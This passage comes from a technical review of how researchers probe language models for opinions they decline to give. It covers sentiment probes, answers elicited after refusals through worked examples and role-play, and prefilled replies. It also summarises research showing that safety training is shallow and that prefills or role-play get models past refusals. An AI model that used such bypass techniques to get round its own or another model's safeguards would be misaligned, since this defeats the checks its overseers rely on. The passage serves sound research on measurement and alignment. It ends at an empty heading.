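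Suppose the activations have two coordinates. The first, u, is how pleasant a word's associations are. The second, v, is how far the model approves of the thing the word names. "Happy" is (1, 0) and "sad" is (−1, 0), because the model takes no side on emotions. If training gives θ = (0.8, 0), the words score 0.8 and −0.8, and

P(happy preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.6)) ≈ 0.83

Suppose a model favours the death penalty. "Execution" is (−1, 1), a grim word for something the model approves of, and "life imprisonment" is (−0.5, −1). The probe scores them −0.8 and −0.4, so the probability that the model prefers execution is 1 / (1 + e^0.4), or about 0.40. The researcher therefore reports that the model leans mildly against the death penalty, when it actually favours it.

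The weight on v is zero because v never varies in the training pairs, the same gap that made a probe score some refused questions at zero in the previous section. If θ had started from random values, the weight on v would have kept its random value throughout training. Different starting values can therefore produce different probes, because there are far fewer training pairs than coordinates and the pairs can't vary in every direction. Tang and colleagues argue that chance alignment of this sort isn't a worry because the loss is convex and any reasonable optimiser will reach the same probe, but that would require pairs that do vary in every direction. Starting from zero, or penalising large weights, removes only this randomness.

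If the model used a single coordinate for both pleasantness and approval, the same probe would correctly read its opinion on the death penalty. So the method depends on how a real model represents the two properties, and the training data contain no information about that.

### Labels from the model and labels from people

The harmless training sets are small. One has 50 moral actions, such as helping, and 50 immoral ones, such as stealing. Another has 150 positive and 150 negative emotions. The third has 500 pairs of random whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. Tang and colleagues kept a fifth of each set for testing.

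For seven models (three sizes of CodeLLaMA, three of LLaMA-2, and Mistral), the labels are the models' own answers. The other six did not answer coherently enough, so their labels record how people had sorted the words. Tang and colleagues prefer the model's answers where they can get them, arguing that a study of the model's preferences should treat the model as the ground truth.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue similarly in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that a probe for factual truth trained on human-assigned labels may pick up the labellers' choices, and that researchers generally don't know which facts the model has learned.

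The principle is sound, but it makes little difference on these sets. Any model that knows English will call "grateful" more positive than "panic", and so will any person, so the two kinds of label are nearly identical. Such answers reflect what the model knows about words. They would reveal the model's own leaning only on pairs where models or people differ, and Tang and colleagues chose their training words because nobody disputes them. They detected no difference in accuracy between the two kinds of probe, although they were also comparing different models.

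### Transfer between harmless tasks

Before testing political questions, Tang and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on one harmless set could rank another. They compared the probe with the word embedding association test (WEAT), an older method that needs no training. WEAT measures whether a word's vector is closer, by average cosine distance, to a set of positive words or a set of negative ones.

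The Bradley-Terry probe reached 93 per cent accuracy across the six possible transfers, such as training on emotions and testing on numbers, and WEAT reached 91 per cent. Layers between 30 and 60 per cent of the way through the models worked best, averaging 95 per cent accuracy within tasks, compared with 84 per cent for the other layers. The best layer was on average 49 per cent of the way through, so Tang and colleagues used the middle layer of every model for the contested pairs.

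The 93 per cent is less demanding than it looks. Moral actions and pleasant emotions are both sets of nice words, so a probe for niceness should carry over from one to the other. Numbers look unrelated to either, but the prompt asks which number is "more positive", and about half of the random pairs contain one negative and one positive number. A probe that detects only the minus sign gets that half right and guesses the rest:

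0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

Two of the six transfers test the probe on numbers. A probe that scored 75 per cent on those two and 100 per cent on the other four would average 91.7 per cent. The real probes may well detect more than such a probe would, since most of them score above 75 per cent when trained and tested on numbers. Still, a probe could average 93 per cent without detecting preference in general.

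### Win rates on contested pairs

The contested sets cover nationality, politics, religion and careers. They include 57 Eastern and 138 Western countries, 70 left- and right-wing ideologies, 98 authoritarian and libertarian ones, ten branches of each of three religions, and 100 occupations with "male" or "female" in front. GPT-4 supplied the ideologies and religious branches, and the researchers checked them by hand. A group's win rate is the share of pairs in which a probe ranks that group's member higher, averaged over the probes trained on actions, emotions and numbers.

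| Model | Labels from | Left over right (%) | Libertarian over authoritarian (%) | Europe over Africa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLLaMA 7B | model | 52.4 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| CodeLLaMA 13B | model | 58.3 | 55.8 | 40.1 |
| CodeLLaMA 34B | model | 57.3 | 56.2 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | model | 73.2 | 75.1 | 54.1 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | model | 69.8 | 69.0 | 59.0 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | model | 64.1 | 60.6 | 59.2 |
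| Mistral 7B | model | 59.6 | 60.1 | 65.6 |
| MPT-Instruct 7B | people | 61.9 | 61.4 | 55.9 |
| MPT-Instruct 30B | people | 59.0 | 55.3 | 48.7 |
| WizardVicuna 13B | people | 61.1 | 62.5 | 56.1 |
| WizardVicuna 13B, uncensored | people | 65.3 | 66.7 | 47.6 |
| GPT-J 6B | people | 71.3 | 63.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-J 6B, forum version | people | 44.7 | 68.1 | 67.3 |

Twelve of the thirteen models rank left-wing terms above right-wing ones more often than not, and all thirteen rank libertarian terms above authoritarian ones. Of the two WizardVicuna models, the one without safety training leans the same way as the one with it, but slightly more strongly.

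The manuscript's discussion does not always match these numbers. It claims that every model except CodeLLaMA 13B prefers African countries to European ones, but in the results, ten of the thirteen prefer European ones, and CodeLLaMA 13B is the clearest exception. It also claims that all thirteen favour Western over Eastern countries, but two fall just below half.

A win rate also hides which terms produce it. Suppose a fifth of the right-wing terms are words like "fascism" that lose every comparison, while the others win exactly half of theirs. The left's win rate is then

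0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

which is almost exactly Mistral's figure. A model could get this score with no lean at all between ordinary conservatism and ordinary social democracy. The significance tests don't help much here, because they treat the pairs as independent. If the 70 ideologies divide evenly, they form 1,225 pairs, but each term appears in 35 of them, and one unpopular term can shift all 35.

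### Political lean or pleasant words

All of the training labels mean "more positive" or, for numbers, "larger". Someone who supports capital punishment can agree that "execution" is a less positive word than "rehabilitation". In the worked example on Tang and colleagues' code page, a probe trained on ten emotion words compares party names. They conclude that Mistral associates "democrat" and "libertarian" with more positive emotions than "republican" and "authoritarian". This claim about association is easier to defend than a claim that the model "prefers" left-wing politics. The sample output ranks "democrat" above "libertarian" once and below it once, because a word's activations change with the prompt around it.

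The probe may also respond to properties unrelated to sentiment, such as word frequency. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) studied older embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. The vectors of common words were more similar to one another than those of other words, even after the researchers destroyed the training text's meaning by shuffling it. In a controlled experiment, changing how often words occurred could reverse the sign of a measured bias. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) also reports that two common types of embedding tended to make frequent words look male.

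Both studies used measures like WEAT on static vectors, so their results may not carry over to the middle layers of a language model. Still, if the positive emotion words in the training set are more common than the negative ones, θ can put some weight on frequency, and the ideologies people write about most will then score higher. A researcher could check for this by matching the positive and negative training words on frequency.

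Even a model's actual choices can follow such features. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) had models choose between names and between numbers, presenting each pair in both orders and with up to 50 prompts. Many features appeared in the winning names and numbers significantly more or less often than chance would predict.

Tang and colleagues' main defence is to average over three training sets. If the emotion probe weights frequency and the number probe weights length, averaging cuts each error to a third. They also kept political and religious vocabulary out of the training words, so that "reform" could not raise the score of "reformationist". These are good precautions against accidents in one set, but they can't remove anything the three sets share. All three use the same prompt, which contains "more positive", so each probe measures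 sentiment, and averaging them measures sentiment more accurately.

The Bradley-Terry formula also has no outcome for indifference. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that true/false probes force contested claims and unknown facts into one of two classes, and they add a third class for statements that are neither. Their "neither" examples are about invented places, drugs and words, so the class may not fit political disputes. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so in 48.2 to 100 per cent of questions about their stated preferences. A Bradley-Terry probe would hide these answers, because it would still rank one option higher in most of those pairs.

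### A model retrained on a far-right forum

The most informative check in the manuscript compares GPT-J with a copy further trained on posts from 4chan's far-right politics board. The left's win rate fell from 71.3 to 44.7 per cent, making the copy the only model that ranked right-wing terms higher overall.

Several other scores also moved as one might expect. Western countries rose from 48.0 to 62.4 per cent against Eastern ones, jobs labelled "female" fell from 57.7 to 46.0 per cent against the same jobs labelled "male", and Judaism fell from 57.9 to 44.4 per cent. Islam's rise from 35.2 to 41.8 per cent seems odd for that forum, but each religion's rate depends on the other two, and Judaism's fall would have lifted Islam's.

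This shows that the score depends on what the model has read. A probe that responded only to fixed properties of the words, such as their length, would not have changed so much between two copies of the same model. (Tang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each copy, and a single comparison cannot show how much of the change came from that.)

The fall in the score doesn't show that the score measures an opinion. The forum's users insult the left and praise the right, so training on their posts changes which words appear near pleasant ones as well as which side the model would take. Either change could explain the fall. GPT-J also lacks the instruction training that teaches an assistant to refuse, so the comparison can't test whether a probe recovers something the model withholds. A better experiment would train a model to favour the death penalty using calm policy documents that describe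 executions as grim but necessary. The score for "execution" should then rise if the probe reads approval, but stay the same if it reads pleasantness.

### Truth, assent and preference

Later researchers have replaced word sentiment with other uncontested material. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, used factual truth. They retrained whole models as reward models, which give a text a single score, to score true statements above false ones. The retrained models then scored 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

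The researchers had already removed the little political content they found in the training data. They also trained a simple model on short word sequences to test whether style explained the result, and it plausibly did for only one of the four datasets. On the death penalty the effect reversed, with right-leaning statements ahead by about 0.15 (the overall lean of −0.050 plus the topic's own term of +0.201). So training on undisputed facts can produce consistent political scores, but the researchers can't tell whether those scores reflect the model's politics, a real correlation between facts and party positions, or some quirk of the data.

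*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) bears directly on whether pleasantness and approval share a direction. Lu, Song and Wang asked Qwen2.5-14B to support or oppose 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." Using a balanced subset, they found the direction along which the model's activations varied most just before it answered. Positions along this direction had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's decisions.

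They then took activations from the model as it judged single words positive or negative. Positions along the political direction correlated at 0.964 with positions along a direction derived from the words themselves. For statements about alphabetical order, such as whether "a" comes before "b", the equivalent correlation was 0.995. Pushing the activations along the political direction also changed how all eight models they tested classified news headlines by sentiment.

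Lu and colleagues' result is the best evidence for Tang and colleagues' assumption, because support for a contested policy and the pleasantness of a word seem to share a direction. But it also makes the probe's output harder to interpret. If one direction carries "I support this", "this word is pleasant" and "this statement is correct", a high score could mean any of the three. The correlations are also weaker evidence than they appear, since any two directions that each separate positive words from negative ones will correlate strongly across those words. And Lu and colleagues read the activations just before the model answers, while Tang and colleagues read them at the word, where the model may not have judged anything yet.

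Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, get closer to the model's own preferences by taking the labels from its choices. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to carry out, then fitted utilities to the choices and trained a probe to predict those utilities, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The 6,000 tasks range from mathematics to harmful requests, so the training set is not entirely harmless, but the researchers also tested the probe on each of 14 topics after training it on the other 13. The correlation with the utilities fell only from 0.867 to 0.834 on Gemma and from 0.943 to 0.872 on Qwen.

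The researchers also tested the sentiment objection by keeping a task fixed and changing the model's attitude to it. When the prompt included "You adore cheese", or the opposite, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese changed with the model's choices. Across all the topics tested, the correlation was about 0.95. A probe that read only the words of the task would have given the same score each time. In Gemma, adding the probe's direction to one task's activations and subtracting it from the other's raised the chance of choosing the first task from about 1 to about 99 per cent. The same intervention had no comparable effect on Qwen.

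The results on politics are weaker. Gilg and colleagues turned survey questions into first-person statements of opinion, presented them as the model's own words, and compared the probe's scores for the two parties' positions. A second probe, trained on the same utilities but using the output of a separate text-encoding model, separated the parties about as well. That encoder may carry some evaluative information of its own, but the separation is poor evidence of Gemma's or Qwen's own opinions if it can be achieved without their activations.

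An earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reports a result that favours leaving refused questions out of the training set. On another model, GPT-OSS-120B, the probe did badly on safety-related topics, where the model refused about 26 to 35 per cent of the time, but it did better on those topics when they were left out of its training data. The write-up attributes this to refusals distorting the utilities, so that training on those topics taught the probe bad labels. However, the probe was also tested against the distorted utilities, so the result can't show how accurate the probe trained without those topics was.

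## Answers obtained after the model has refused

A probe trained on labels from harmless questions has to work on the questions a model declines. Shrivastava and Holtzman instead took their labels from the declined questions. After the model refused, they changed the prompt around the question to get an answer, and used these elicited answers as labels.

After the model refused, the researchers used two kinds of prompt to get an answer. One puts example questions and answers before the real question. The other has the model role-play an unscrupulous character. (Prefills, which supply the first words of the model's reply, are a different technique.) Either prompt gives the researchers a label they didn't have before, but it is hard to tell how much of the label comes from the model and how much from the prompt.

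### Numbers about countries, jobs and people

All the questions ask for a number. They cover 222 countries and territories, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders who held power between 1989 and 2023, and 1,000 invented names. The questions about each group cover 11 to 14 attributes, such as a country's homicide rate, an occupation's divorce rate, or the weight an invented person can lift. The models were the 9-billion and 2-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and Yi-6B-Chat from the Chinese company 01.AI.

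On average the models refused 63 per cent of the plain questions, but the rate depended heavily on the model and the attribute.

| Question | Gemma 9B refused (%) | Gemma 2B refused (%) | Yi 6B refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average IQ in an occupation | 80 | 84 | 22 |
| Share of women in an occupation | 10 | 100 | 7 |
| Yearly income in an occupation | 0 | 100 | 93 |
| Share of a leader's statements that are lies | 97 | 100 | 47 |
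| Height of a leader | 0 | 57 | 15 |
| Age of an invented person | 88 | 100 | 84 |

The larger Gemma gives the income of any occupation on request, so a probe that predicts its income figures reveals nothing that the model withholds. The same probe on the smaller Gemma would predict numbers that the model never gives unprompted.

The researchers recorded one answer per item, choosing the most likely token at every step, and used the first number in the relevant part of the reply as the label. They therefore could not measure how much the number would vary between tries. They dropped items where the elicitation failed. The worked examples never failed, but the role-play succeeded only 81 per cent of the time on average, and much less often in some cases. On the smaller Gemma, it produced a substance-abuse rate for 14 of the 222 countries and an average IQ for none of the countries the model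 had refused. As with refusals under forced choice, the remaining items may differ from the dropped ones.

The activations came from the neutral sentence described earlier, which only names the country, job or person. The researchers fitted a separate probe for each attribute and layer, then reported the layer whose predictions correlated best with the elicited answers on held-out items.

Reporting the best layer inflates the results a little. With 45 held-out countries, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.15, and the highest of ten independent ones averages about 0.23. Layers are far from independent, so the real inflation is smaller. Kazei (2026) similarly warns, in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, that choosing the best of 29 correlated layers could produce margins of a couple of percentage points. The inflation can't explain a correlation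 of 0.8, but it could account for some of the weakest results.

### How well the probes predicted the answers

On the larger Gemma, most correlations were around 0.7 and some exceeded 0.9. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in the labels that a linear prediction accounts for, which is about half at 0.7 and more than four fifths above 0.9. Probes on the other two models did considerably worse, though many reached about 0.6, or a little over a third of the variation. Countries gave the best results on average, and the correlation for a country's average IQ exceeded 0.8 across the models. Answers from the worked examples were mostly easier to predict than answers from the role-play.

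Results were weaker for political figures and invented names. Shrivastava and Holtzman suggest that the elicited answers may vary too much for a linear probe to capture, or that the models may have no linear representation of these attributes.

The invented names are a useful control because there are no facts about these people for a model to have learned. If it gives Margaret a lower height than Bruno, the difference can only come from its associations with the names. A probe that predicts those heights is detecting a stereotype about names, and its correlation roughly shows how predictable a made-up answer can be. On this view, the gap in correlation between countries and invented names is better evidence of stored estimates than the high correlations for countries are on their own.

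### What the neutral sentence rules out

The neutral sentence names the occupation but does not mention IQ, income or divorce, so the probe can use only what the model associates with the occupation before anyone asks the question. If the researchers had saved activations from the question itself, the probe might have picked up the number the model was about to write.

Those associations need not include an estimate of the attribute. Suppose a model represents how rich each country is, on a scale w from 0 to 10, but has no estimate of their average IQs. If a prompt requires an average IQ, the model computes 70 + 3w. The neutral activations carry w, so a probe could predict every answer from them, even though the model had no IQ estimate before the prompt required one.

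In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) trained ridge probes on real statistics for regions and companies. For most of the financial variables of listed American firms, the probes worked as well on activations from the company name alone as on activations from a prompt that named the variable.

The same could happen with policies. A model's activations for "abolishing the death penalty" probably carry information about who supports abolition. If the model, once forced to answer, chooses the policies it associates with educated people, a probe on the neutral sentence will predict its answers well. The probe's accuracy would not show that the model favoured abolition before the researcher pressed it.

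### Answers made up for the prompt

Let o be the part of an elicited answer that the model would give under any reasonable prompt, and s the part that depends on this particular prompt. Suppose the two are unrelated, they vary equally, and nothing in the neutral activations predicts s. Then even a perfect probe for o has a limited correlation with the labels:

√(var(o) / (var(o) + var(s))) = √(1/2) ≈ 0.71

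A probe trained on activations from the eliciting prompt can use both parts and could in principle reach 1. So if models partly make up their answers to suit the prompt, probes should do better when they use activations from that prompt.

The prompts usually raised the correlation. The gains were more consistent with the worked examples than with the role-play, where the change ranged from a loss of 0.3 to a gain of 0.9. Shrivastava and Holtzman interpret this in two incompatible ways. When they report the result, they say the models may be confabulating in response to the prompt. In their discussion, they call the improvement surprisingly small and conclude that such prompts do uncover latent "beliefs". A rise from 0.7 to 0.8 is hard to call small, because it increases the explained variation from 49 to 64 per cent.

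But a gain of this kind doesn't prove that the model invented the answer either. Buckmann and colleagues found that prompts naming the statistic gave better probes than names alone in all their regional datasets. Their labels were official figures, which no prompt could have influenced. Asking for a quantity can bring existing knowledge into the activations the probe reads, so the comparison can't distinguish invention from existing knowledge.

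A more direct test would be to elicit every answer twice, with different worked examples each time, and correlate the two sets of numbers. If the same assumptions hold and the prompt effects in the two sets are unrelated, the correlation is var(o)/(var(o) + var(s)), or 0.5 in the example above. This test doesn't require training a probe. If both prompts bring out the same stereotype, though, the test would still count it as part of o.

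Whether a model invents an answer probably depends on why it refused. Kazei tested Qwen3-1.7B on 488 questions about events after its training data ended, and it declined 147 of them. He then suppressed the refusal on 30 of those. The model had little knowledge to reveal, so it mostly guessed, and 77 per cent of the replies were wrong answers while 17 per cent were still refusals.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Chinese models that have learned certain political facts but usually suppress them. Giving the models worked examples made their answers more truthful, including those of very large models such as DeepSeek-R1 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The examples contained nothing about the censored topics, so the added facts must have come from the models. Even examples from unrelated conversations helped,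 which suggests that much of the effect comes from making the models less likely to refuse. No technique removed all the false answers.

Both studies could distinguish knowledge from invention because they had correct answers to compare with. Shrivastava and Holtzman's questions probably include both kinds of refusal, since the questions were chosen to provoke refusals over harm or uncertainty. When a model refuses to give an opinion on the death penalty, training discourages the answer, as in the Chinese case. But no answer key exists, and the model may have no opinion to withhold, just as it has no knowledge of an invented person's age.

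### The check against pairwise comparisons

If the elicited numbers reflect something stable, they should agree with the model's answers to a different kind of question. To test this, the researchers had the model compare pairs of items and converted the results to scores with a Bradley-Terry model. They drew 15,000 random pairs for each type of item, which covered about 61 per cent of the possible pairs of countries but only 3 per cent of the pairs of occupations, so each occupation appeared in about 32 comparisons.

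The rank correlations above 0.7 mentioned earlier, for IQ and the share of women in occupations, came from the larger Gemma. Agreement with the comparisons was stronger on average for countries, and it also tended to be strong for attributes that the probes predicted well. These figures, too, come from the best layer for each attribute. The larger Gemma refuses to give the share of women for only one occupation in ten, so one of these two examples concerns a number it rarely withholds.

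The comparisons have one advantage, because a prompt that raises every estimate by the same amount does not change the order of any two items. Such a shift therefore cannot explain agreement with the comparisons.

The check is weak because the researchers also used worked examples to elicit the comparisons. The role-play didn't work in this format, and neither prompt worked for invented names, so there is no comparison score from an independent method. If worked examples lead a model to fall back on stereotypes, they will do so whether it is giving a number or choosing between two jobs. The two results will then agree, so a stereotype that the model uses only when pushed would easily pass the check.

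Shrivastava and Holtzman also say that the models actively use the information that the probes decode. A correlation between two sets of outputs can't establish that. A probe can decode information that doesn't appear in a model's answers, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*. When they told Qwen2.5-7B to withhold its answer to questions with two options, a linear probe recovered the correct option perfectly, although the model never gave it. Better evidence of use would come from a task the model doesn't refuse, such as advising people in different jobs on what to study. Shrivastava and Holtzman describe this example but leave such tasks to future work.

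### Larger models

All three of their models are small by current standards, and no one seems to have directly replicated the work on larger ones. Liu and colleagues have the closest design, but their main model is smaller than the larger Gemma, and their models were prompted to refuse.

Indirect evidence suggests that probes improve with model size but that their labels may not. In Buckmann and colleagues' tests, probes for real statistics became steadily more accurate as models grew from 1 to 70 billion parameters, so a larger model's activations should predict more about a country or an occupation. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) reports that answers obtained by bypassing a refusal lose accuracy, and that the loss was about as large for a model with 405 billion parameters as for versions with 8 and 70 billion. If both results apply to withheld opinions, a probe on a larger model would predict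 the elicited answers better, but those answers would be no closer to what the model would say freely.

### What the elicitation adds to the labels

The worked examples contained random numbers within a plausible range, attached to made-up countries, jobs or people. *CBEval* (2024) suggests that a prompt with several high numbers may lead a model to answer with high numbers itself, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. Suppose the elicited label is a weighted average of the model's own estimate e and the average example answer a:

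y = (1 − k)e + ka

With k = 0.5 and examples that average 80, estimates of 20, 40 and 60 become labels of 50, 60 and 70. The labels are all too high, and the gaps between them have halved. Yet they correlate perfectly with the estimates, so a probe's reported correlation would not reveal the problem.

This matters more for opinions, where zero separates support from opposition. Suppose −1 is strong opposition, +1 is strong support, and the examples average 0.6. A model with leans of −0.4, 0 and +0.4 on three policies then gives labels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so it appears to favour all three, including the one it opposes. A researcher could elicit every answer again with the examples' answers reversed, so that they average −0.6, and then average the two labels. The examples' average, a, cancels out, leaving (1 − k)e, which has the same sign as the model's lean, e. This works only if the examples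 shift the answers by the same amount in both directions. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) uses another control that would work here, replacing the number in the prompt with a string of Xs that takes up the same number of tokens.

The role-play prompt affects the labels differently. An unscrupulous character may be expected to think that most people lie, which would raise the dishonesty estimate for every occupation. If the character is also supposed to despise lawyers more than nurses, the ranking of occupations changes too, and a probe trained on these labels learns the character's contempt along with the model's estimate. Comparing the two prompts would help, because answers obtained with worked examples should not reflect a character's contempt.

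Neither prompt would remove stereotypes that are common in the training text. For attributes that few people have measured well, such as average IQ by occupation, that text contains mostly remarks and jokes, and a model may not reproduce them faithfully. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) asked people and two models to predict how members of various social groups would interpret abstract images. The models' stereotypes differed from people's in strength, structure and content. So an elicited estimate about a group is poor evidence of both what the group is like and what the public believes about it.

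### Estimates about groups and opinions on policies

Most of these labels are estimates, whereas a withheld opinion on the death penalty is a view about what the state should do. A model can estimate that 30 per cent of people in some occupation have a criminal record and still support or oppose background checks for that job. The homicide rate it gives for a country doesn't show whether it wants that country to execute murderers. Someone who trained a probe on such numbers and reported the model's politics would be inferring opinions that the labels don't record.

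Some of the attributes are closer to opinions than others. A country's population has a correct value that anyone can look up. The share of a politician's statements that are lies depends partly on what counts as a lie and whom one trusts to count them. A 0-to-100 score for a country's attractiveness is mostly a matter of taste. Results on attributes like this last one would be the most relevant to whether the method works for opinions, although rating a country is still different from taking a side in a dispute.

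The design could be adapted by using policies as the items instead of occupations. The neutral sentence would name a policy, and the one attribute would be support for it. The researcher would need several hundred policies, including many that the model declines to discuss, and enough different prompts to estimate how much each prompt contributes. The role-play prompt would be harder to justify. A model playing someone ruthless will probably approve of executions, because readers expect that of such a character, so the label would be "favour" whatever the model's own lean.

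## Prefilled answers

In a prefill, the researcher writes the first few words of the model's reply, and the model continues as if it had written them. The worked examples and role-play in the previous section, by contrast, come before the reply.

Prefilling works because a language model computes the probability of each token from everything that comes before it, including the reply so far. When someone asks an assistant whether the government should tax sugary drinks, the most likely reply may start by surveying the arguments. If the reply already reads "Of the two options, I prefer", most natural continuations name an option. The model can still write "not to choose", but it is much less likely to avoid the question.

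A researcher could get the same answers more slowly without a prefill, by asking the plain question over and over and keeping only the replies that happen to start with the chosen words:

P(answer | opening) = P(opening, then answer) / P(opening)

Suppose the model starts with those words once in 10,000 tries, and 7 out of 10 such replies favour the tax. Prefilling then gives "favour" 70 per cent of the time, provided the model samples tokens at their computed probabilities. This is the same division that removed refusals from a forced choice. It has the same weakness, because the other 9,999 replies might have split differently.

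### Refusals and the first few tokens

Prefills also work well because training seems to change mostly the start of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave models 330 harmful requests. The instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time. Further training mainly has to teach a model to start a refusal, because the base model, which has had no refusal training, can already finish one. When the researchers put a refusal at the start of the base model's reply, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 per cent to 2.1 per cent.

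When the researchers gave instruction-tuned models the beginning of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50 per cent as the opening got longer. They also found that the next-token probabilities of instruction-tuned and base models along harmful answers differed far more over the first few tokens than later on.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People rarely write answers that start by complying and then refuse, so the data contains few examples. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own replies, and once nearly all of those start with a refusal, training does little to change what would follow a different start. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that training methods usually penalise large departures from the earlier model, which favours changing only a few tokens.

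Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training acts most strongly on the first few tokens of a reply. In supervised training, the update to the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A first word with p = 0.1 therefore gets an update 18 times as large as a later word with p = 0.95. Their proof assumes that p approaches 1 later in the reply. In two Llama base models, p rose sharply after the first few tokens, but to values around 0.5, which the researchers argue are already high for ordinary prose. The effect is therefore weaker in practice than in the proof. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the same pattern to early tokens affecting every later prediction and so receiving a stronger training signal.

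The problem persists, although some newer training methods reduce it. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), refusal rates fell to between 0 and about 15 per cent as the prefilled harmful text grew to 2,500 tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times more strongly at positions 20 to 100 of the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow in this sense, and tests a design that has the model write an assessment and a decision before it answers. A short prefill may therefore work less well on future models. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence comes from selected models and settings.

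A prefill can change a model's text while its activations still encode that the request is sensitive. *Any-Depth Alignment* also found that a model partway through a harmful reply often refused once the marker that opens an assistant's turn was inserted. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work showing that models can encode harmfulness separately from refusal. So activations saved after a prefill may still encode how contentious the question is, which can contaminate a probe as it did in the two-coordinate example.

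All of these experiments used harmful requests, and hedges may behave differently. A refusal is usually clear from its first words, but a hedge can start like an answer ("A tax would reduce consumption") and become noncommittal two sentences later. If training mostly changes the first few tokens here too, the instruction-tuned model's later predictions will resemble the base model's, so a prefilled answer may reflect the views in the training text more than any leaning of the assistant itself.

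### Two openings for a question about a tax

Suppose the question offers two options, introducing a tax on sugary drinks or leaving them untaxed. All the numbers in this example and the next are invented. Without a prefill, the words that would name an option have a combined probability of 0.03. After "Of the two options, I prefer", "introducing" has a probability of 0.56 and "leaving" 0.24, while the remaining 0.20 goes to words such as "not". The option mass has risen from 0.03 to 0.80, and the log-odds in favour of the tax are

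ln(0.56 / 0.24) ≈ 0.85

Tests on questions that have correct answers support using a neutral opening. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, a fixed opening raised Gemma-2-9B's first-token accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on average, and prefills consistently worked better than instructions in the prompt.

"Yes, because" also produces an answer, but the researcher has chosen the opinion and the model only has to give reasons for it. The model would argue for the tax here, and it would probably argue for abolition if the question asked whether to abolish the tax. Every label collected this way would be "yes", so a probe would have nothing to learn. If the researcher used "No, because" for half the questions, the labels would mostly reflect which opening each question got.

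The neutral opening is safer, but it still has some influence on the answer because "I prefer" suggests a speaker with personal tastes. The model may also tend to choose whichever option the question lists first.

### Averaging over opposite openings

A researcher can cancel some of this influence by using two openings that push in opposite directions, as with the reversed worked examples in the previous section. The researcher grants in one opening that there is a good case for the tax, and in the other that there is a good case against it. Both openings end with "Of the two options, I prefer", which leaves the answer open, unlike "Yes, because". The researcher runs each opening with the options in both orders.

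Suppose the model leans towards the tax by 0.4 in log-odds, the openings shift the answer by 1.2 in one direction or the other, and an option gains 0.6 from being listed first.

| Opening | Option listed first | Log-odds for the tax | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Tax | 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2.2 | 0.90 |
| Supportive | No tax | 0.4 + 1.2 − 0.6 = 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Critical | Tax | 0.4 − 1.2 + 0.6 = −0.2 | 0.45 |
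| Critical | No tax | 0.4 − 1.2 − 0.6 = −1.4 | 0.20 |

The four log-odds average to 0.4, which recovers the lean exactly and corresponds to a probability of 0.60. Averaging the probabilities instead would give 0.57, because the pushes in this example add up on the log-odds scale, not the probability scale.

The openings cancel only because their pushes are equal and opposite. If the supportive opening adds u and the critical one subtracts v, the average over both is

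o + (u − v)/2

where o is the lean. If the leftover term is the same for every question, it only moves the zero point. The researcher could estimate that shift from questions on which the model should have no lean, such as a choice between two invented policies with meaningless names.

A leftover that differs from question to question is a harder problem. Suppose the model also leans 0.4 towards an inheritance tax, but the critical opening has little effect on that question.

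| Tax | Lean | Log-odds, supportive opening | Log-odds, critical opening | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugary drinks | 0.4 | 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6 | 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Inheritances | 0.4 | 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.9 |

The model now seems to favour the inheritance tax more than twice as strongly. The researcher can't detect the error from the two log-odds, 1.6 and 0.2, because they would be the same if the true lean were 0.9 and the openings pushed it by 0.7 in opposite directions. More pairs of openings would help if their leftovers were unrelated, but not if they all failed on the inheritance tax for the same reason, for example because people write about it in unusually one-sided terms.

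A probe trained on such averages should use activations from the question alone, saved before the researcher adds any opening to the answer, so that the probe can't detect the researcher's words.

### Openings that contradict a stable preference

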